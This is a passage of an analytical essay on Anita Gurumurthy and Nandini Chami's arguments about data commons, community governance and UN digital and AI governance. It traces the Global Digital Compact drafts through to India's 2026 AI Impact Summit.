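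Gurumurthy and Chami's other answer is that sovereignty should belong to communities as well as states, which raises the question of who counts as a community. Van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia (2024), in *Data commons*, define a data commons as a community that governs its data and its own relationships. The semi-commons avoids the need to define such a community because the law decides who gets access, but it gives the state more say. Handing decisions to a village or cooperative would reduce the state's role but give more power to whoever dominates locally, which in an Indian village may mean men from a landowning caste.

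Fia and van Maanen (2025), in *Through thick and thin*, examine this problem in work on data commons generally, without discussing Chami. They find that writers and policymakers use "community" loosely and often assume that people have the means to govern themselves, though the most disadvantaged are the least likely to have them. They also distinguish "thin" communities, which members can leave easily, from "thick" ones, which bind members closely and are hard to leave.

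Users of a period app form a thin community. Most have never met and would struggle to make decisions together, but any of them can leave by deleting the app. Farmers in a village are a thick community and may find it easier to organise. But a woman who disagrees with the village leaders cannot easily move away, so the rules for making decisions matter much more to her than to an app user.

A commons can begin before its community has fully formed. Fia and van Maanen cite Elinor Ostrom, a scholar of shared resources, who held that government policy can help people cooperate and that a sense of community may grow from this. Her view supports Gurumurthy and Chami's hope that public institutions could build collective control over data. It also makes the early rules important, because they determine who has a say while the group is forming.

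In 2021, Gurumurthy and Chami noted that the same data can involve many communities, which complicates membership and representation. In *Beyond data bodies*, they warn of "elite capture" and "local patriarchies" and call for rules against them, but do not say what the rules should be.

For AgriStack, Gurumurthy and colleagues suggest that farmer producer organisations, through which farmers buy and sell together, could manage consent because they have the community's trust. They cite another IT for Change paper for this. They would also attach rights over non-personal data to the "farm unit" so that the rights continue over time. But many tenants have no written lease, and women do much of India's farm work while holding title to far less of its land. If the landowner speaks for the farm, the people who work on it may have no say. The proposed board would hear grievances, but the brief does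 not propose reserving seats for women, tenants or labourers in the organisations that would act for them.

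## The United Nations and the Global South in digital and AI governance

Governments, companies and campaigners have argued at the United Nations for more than twenty years over who should make the rules for digital technology. The argument took shape at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Developing countries wanted governments to make public policy for the internet together. The final agreement, the Tunis Agenda, created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that anyone can join but that has no power to make decisions. It also promised "enhanced cooperation", a process in which governments would develop international policy on an equal footing.

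Enhanced cooperation has achieved very little. Two UN working groups failed to agree on what it should involve. Gurumurthy and Chami blame the United States and its technology companies, which they say treated the forum as if it were the promised process. This is one side's account of a long negotiation, but the forum did outlast the process for governments.

### Why the 2020 Roadmap disappointed them

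In June 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. Chatham House's *Can the UN Roadmap on Digital Cooperation Improve our Digital Future?* (2020) praises its concrete steps, including plans for universal connectivity targets and a definition of affordable internet access.

Gurumurthy and Chami (2021), in *Towards a Global Digital Constitutionalism*, judge the Roadmap a failure. They argue that it did nothing about the shift of rule-making away from the UN to plurilateral forums and to bodies where companies lead in writing technical standards. Bot Populi's *Rescuing Our Common Agenda from the Post Democratic Abyss* gives as examples the OECD's 2019 principles on AI and the G7's 2021 principles on digital trade and data.

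Technical standards are harder to recognise as rules. For example, a committee of engineers that decides how to test a face recognition system also decides whose faces the system has to recognise.

Gurumurthy criticised the Roadmap more fully at the Internet Governance Forum in December 2021, in *Anita Gurumurthy's Statement at IGF session* (Gurumurthy, 2021). The Roadmap drew on the work of a panel that Guterres had appointed in 2018, co-chaired by Alibaba founder Jack Ma and philanthropist Melinda French Gates. According to Gurumurthy, the panel thought that cooperation between governments, companies and civil society was failing for lack of trust and humility. She argued instead that it was failing because the strongest participants dominate any network in which nobody is clearly responsible for the result. She objected most to a proposed high-level body that would rely on private finance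 and offer membership in return for contributions. More than 170 civil society groups had signed a letter against it.

Chatham House and the pair applied different tests to the Roadmap. It could help governments measure who lacks a connection without placing a binding duty on any company.

### The institutions they want

Gurumurthy and Chami want a stronger UN. They argue that it has given companies too much influence and its own digital bodies too little authority. In their 2021 article, they call for a "transformative global constitutionalism", which extends their 2019 demand for binding rules on data and AI to the whole UN system.

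In *Global Digital Compact*, a later chapter written in 2023 before states began negotiating the compact, Gurumurthy and Chami ask for a treaty on digital human rights that would protect people from both states and companies. They want a new UN agency for emerging technologies, comparable to its telecommunications agency. They also want public funding for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, partly from a tax Guterres had suggested on technology companies, and international control of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses. The US government announced in 2014 that it would give up its oversight of ICANN's central functions, but ICANN still has to be an American corporation, which they think leaves it open to political interference.

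Governments would make the decisions, and "people's constituencies" would help set the agenda. The chapter doesn't explain who would choose these constituencies, and the pair's plans for a data commons have the same gap. The chapter also sets a target for 2030 that half the value of the digital economy should go to the poorer half of the population, but gives no method for measuring this.

For data that countries pool, such as health or crop records, they propose a system like the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under the UN's biodiversity convention. The protocol lets a country claim a share of the benefits from its genetic resources and set terms before anyone uses them. A drug company interested in a medicinal plant from Kenya, for instance, would have to negotiate first.

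Gurumurthy and Chami themselves described a weakness in the protocol in August 2024 in the online magazine Bot Populi. Once someone has uploaded the plant's genetic sequence to one of the main international databases, anyone can download it anonymously, so the company can use it without contacting Kenya. They blame the databases' open-access policy and call for new safeguards. But if the protocol works badly once a plant becomes data, it is a doubtful model for resources that were data from the start. A new agreement would need some way to trace copies, and they do not propose one.

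Chami also took these arguments to the Internet Governance Forum, which the pair criticise. The forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* lists her among the speakers at a 2023 session on Southern views of the planned Compact. Digital Watch's machine-generated summary, also titled *A Global Compact for Digital Justice*, reports that she pointed out gaps in the Compact from a Southern perspective, but it is too unreliable to quote.

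### The Global Digital Compact, draft by draft

Negotiations began with a "zero draft" in April 2024. In a commentary for the South Centre (2024), Gurumurthy, Chami, Shreeja Sen and Merrin Muhammed Ashraf welcomed the draft's founding principles, which included gender equality and the equitable participation of all states. They also supported an international scientific panel on AI and a UN service to advise governments and companies on digital human rights. They called the service constructive because a binding agreement on new rights was unlikely soon. This was a realistic concession from Gurumurthy and Chami, who had asked for such a treaty a year earlier.

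They mainly criticized the draft for avoiding the issue of concentrated economic power. They noted that American and Chinese companies accounted for about 90% of the market value of the world's largest digital platforms. The draft nevertheless assumed that sharing data would help every country innovate.

By August, negotiators had reached a fourth revision, and Gurumurthy and Chami criticised it as a return to free-market ideas that had already failed. In October they responded to the adopted Compact in Bot Populi. *The Global Digital Compact*, their article for the communication rights organisation WACC, examines the Compact's treatment of women. The table shows how these commentaries treat four subjects.

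| Subject | Zero draft, April 2024 | Fourth revision, August 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | More "data flows within and between countries", with respect for privacy (para 41) | "Interoperable" mechanisms for data "to flow with trust" (para 46) | Interoperable governance remains an aim; a UN working group will also consider how to share the benefits of data |
| AI | A scientific panel (para 49); existing models adapted to local data (para 50) | Much the same approach to building capacity (para 53) | The panel, and a global dialogue on AI governance |
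| Finance | Hints of public commitments | Mainly private investment; voluntary funding for the Internet Governance Forum (para 29) | Private investment first |
| Rights and gender | Gender equality as a founding principle (para 7) | Protection from "violations, abuses and all forms of discrimination" (para 22) | Support for women's equality and participation, but weak commitments on economic rights |

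The clearest loss is in finance. Gurumurthy and Chami say early drafts hinted at public funding for digital infrastructure, while the final text relies on the market. But the April commentary already called for clear funding commitments, so the zero draft cannot have contained much on funding.

They offer evidence for doubting the market. In 2023 only 5% of the world's people lacked mobile broadband coverage, but another 38% had coverage and did not use it. More than half the countries in Sub-Saharan Africa had missed the UN target for affordable data. These figures are good evidence for helping people pay for a connection but weaker evidence for public ownership of networks, because the market did extend coverage to most people.

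On data, the Compact moved slightly toward Gurumurthy and Chami's position. In April they had complained that the zero draft ignored how countries and communities would share the gains, and the adopted text gave that question to a working group. They called this attempt at global rules "laudable" but still objected to the word "interoperable". Two hospitals in different countries have interoperable data if their computers can read the same file format. Interoperable governance means that the countries' rules on using those files are also compatible. Gurumurthy and Chami fear that the technical term will lead poorer countries to accept rules that suit richer ones.

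Their objection on AI hardly changed between April and August. Both drafts expected developing countries to adapt imported models using local data, but the pair want public money for models that those countries help build. They suggest an international laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, with its own computing equipment.

Their example is a Meta translation model that covered 200 languages, 54 of them African. Two local organisations, Ghana NLP and Lesan, did better than Meta in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, but Gurumurthy and Chami report that Meta's launch drove investment away from local businesses. The case shows that a better local product may not be enough to attract investors, though a single case cannot show how often this happens.

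The pair describe the Compact's approach to gender as "add and stir", meaning that it adds women to an economic plan without changing the plan. In August, they had asked for commitments to people who label data for AI companies in countries such as India and Kenya, often with no guaranteed minimum wage. According to the WACC article, the Compact relies on appeals for corporate responsibility to protect the rights of women who do this work.

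In the preamble to the first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, states recognised a responsibility "to govern technology". The second revision, which the United Nations circulated in June 2024, changed this to a need "to ensure human oversight of technology". It also cited international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The adopted text omits that reference and limits the Compact to "the non-military domain". It therefore does not cover autonomous weapons or military dependence, concerns the pair had discussed in 2019.

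Other assessments of the Compact were more favourable. Jesse and de Mooij (2025), in *Ushering in a New Era of Digital Governance*, call it an overdue but important turning point, because all 193 member states had agreed for the first time on a shared vision. The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025) describes it as a comprehensive roadmap with several proposals on finance. These judgements are compatible with much of the criticism, since proposals on finance do not commit anyone to pay. Criticism also came from outside the South. In CIVICUS's *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*, Peter Micek of the digital rights group Access Now likewise finds the text too weak on holding large technology companies accountable.

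### Should governments decide alone?

Defenders of open forums worry more about governments than companies. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Governance Needs the IGF More Than It Needs a New UN* objects to a new UN office for digital technology in New York, a city it considers unwelcoming to non-state groups, and argues that the money would do more good at the Internet Governance Forum. Such critics find some support in ARTICLE 19's *UN*, a joint statement on the Compact's adopted text, in which civil society groups complained that the negotiating process had lacked robust engagement with them.

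This is a serious problem for Gurumurthy and Chami, because many of the governments that would take part in multilateral talks restrict campaigners at home. If only states can take part, a women's group from such a country may have no way to contradict its own delegation, whereas in an open forum it can at least speak.

They reply that open forums are much less equal than they look. Gurumurthy cited a study in which the United States had 294 civil society organisations represented, as many as 95 other countries combined. Travel grants could reduce that imbalance without giving governments more power, but they would not address the pair's other complaint, that a company with money at stake should not help write the rules it must follow.

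The two sides are closer than their language suggests. In August 2024 the pair wrote approvingly of a model from the 2018 panel, in which talks among states and talks among all interested groups would depend on each other. They said the right mix varies by issue, and they asked for more money and wider representation at the Internet Governance Forum. But they reject the idea that bringing everyone together produces a decision in the public interest. They want rules on who counts as a stakeholder and how states must treat stakeholders' input, and the Compact has no such rules for its AI panel or its data working group.

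The UN's advisers agreed that existing AI governance excluded much of the world. Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* describes the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened in October 2023, as 39 people serving in a personal capacity. Its final report, in September 2024, looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. The body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund for AI, among other measures. Devex's *Who will control the internet* quotes a draft stating that "equity demands that more voices play meaningful roles" in decisions about AI.

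The advisers' remedies would widen participation and pay for some capacity, but they do not include the binding duties on companies that the pair ask for. Joining a dialogue lets a country state its views but gives it no power over a company that holds its citizens' data.

### Is a constitution the right idea?

Some legal scholars doubt that constitutional language suits the problem. According to *Reimagining digital constitutionalism* (2025), digital constitutionalism became prominent after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about mass surveillance, when campaigners proposed bills of rights for the internet. Gurumurthy and Chami have extended the idea from its roots in civil liberties to include the redistribution of economic power.

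*Against digital constitutionalism* argues that private power in the digital economy comes from law rather than from a lack of it. A technology company relies on contracts, patents and trade rules that governments made and courts enforce. On this view, a new charter of rights could leave the source of that power unchanged, and might even make the power look more legitimate.

This objection is strongest against proposals that only add rights. Gurumurthy and Chami are less exposed to it because their 2023 list includes an overhaul of international rules on trade, intellectual property and tax. But the UN is least able to deliver this part of their programme, since trade rules are made mostly at the WTO and in bilateral deals. A constitution that left existing trade agreements in place would do little for a country that had already agreed in one of them not to ask for source code.

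### From the Compact to Delhi

In August 2025 the General Assembly gave the scientific panel 40 seats and scheduled the first two meetings of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) lists control of the infrastructure behind AI among the main problems facing the Dialogue. Gurumurthy and Chami had been asking about such control since 2019. Its appearance in guidance from a New York research centre suggests that the question is no longer marginal, though the Dialogue cannot make binding rules on it.

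Meanwhile, the 20-year review of the WSIS ended. The Global Digital Justice Forum (2025), the coalition to which IT for Change belongs, told the review that the spread of internet connections had not made the world more equal, because a few companies and countries took most of the gains. WACC's *A strategic window for digital justice* reports that states gave the Internet Governance Forum permanent status within the UN in December 2025. This makes the forum's future more secure but gives it no authority to make policy, so the old promise of enhanced cooperation remains unfulfilled.

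A paper from one of the forum's working groups proposes connecting the forum to bodies with more specific tasks. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026*, the paper recommends close coordination with the AI Dialogue and the data governance group, and liaisons to talks on trade and cybersecurity. These links could help campaigners follow negotiations they cannot attend, but would not oblige the negotiators to listen.

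In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the international AI summits to be held in the Global South. IT for Change took part in consultations with three of the summit's seven working groups and organised its own events alongside the summit. At a roundtable on 18 February, "Red Lines to Baselines", more than 40 civil society organisations, researchers and policy specialists discussed what AI governance should require as well as what it should forbid.

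A red line might prohibit governments from using AI to score citizens' behaviour. The roundtable's "baselines" are political, economic and ecological conditions for the whole chain of production, from raw materials to finished systems. They could include a minimum wage for data labellers or a limit on the water a data centre takes from a dry district. Baselines can address harms that a ban on particular uses would miss, but they are harder to negotiate because each one raises somebody's costs. The organisation has not abandoned prohibitions. On the same day, Gurumurthy spoke at a panel on a multilateral agreement to enforce red lines.

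IT for Change's account of the summit names Gurumurthy and several colleagues as speakers but not Chami, so the idea of baselines belongs to the organisation and its partners. The organisation also held a closed "multistakeholder dialogue" with the Australian government and others on public control of digital infrastructure. This fits the pair's distinction between discussing policy with many groups and letting all of them decide it, though the closed format is awkward given their criticism of elite influence.

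The South Centre argued in May 2026 that the summit showed developing countries' concerns could lead the international agenda. Gurumurthy and Chami were less confident about the host because of its recent position on digital trade.
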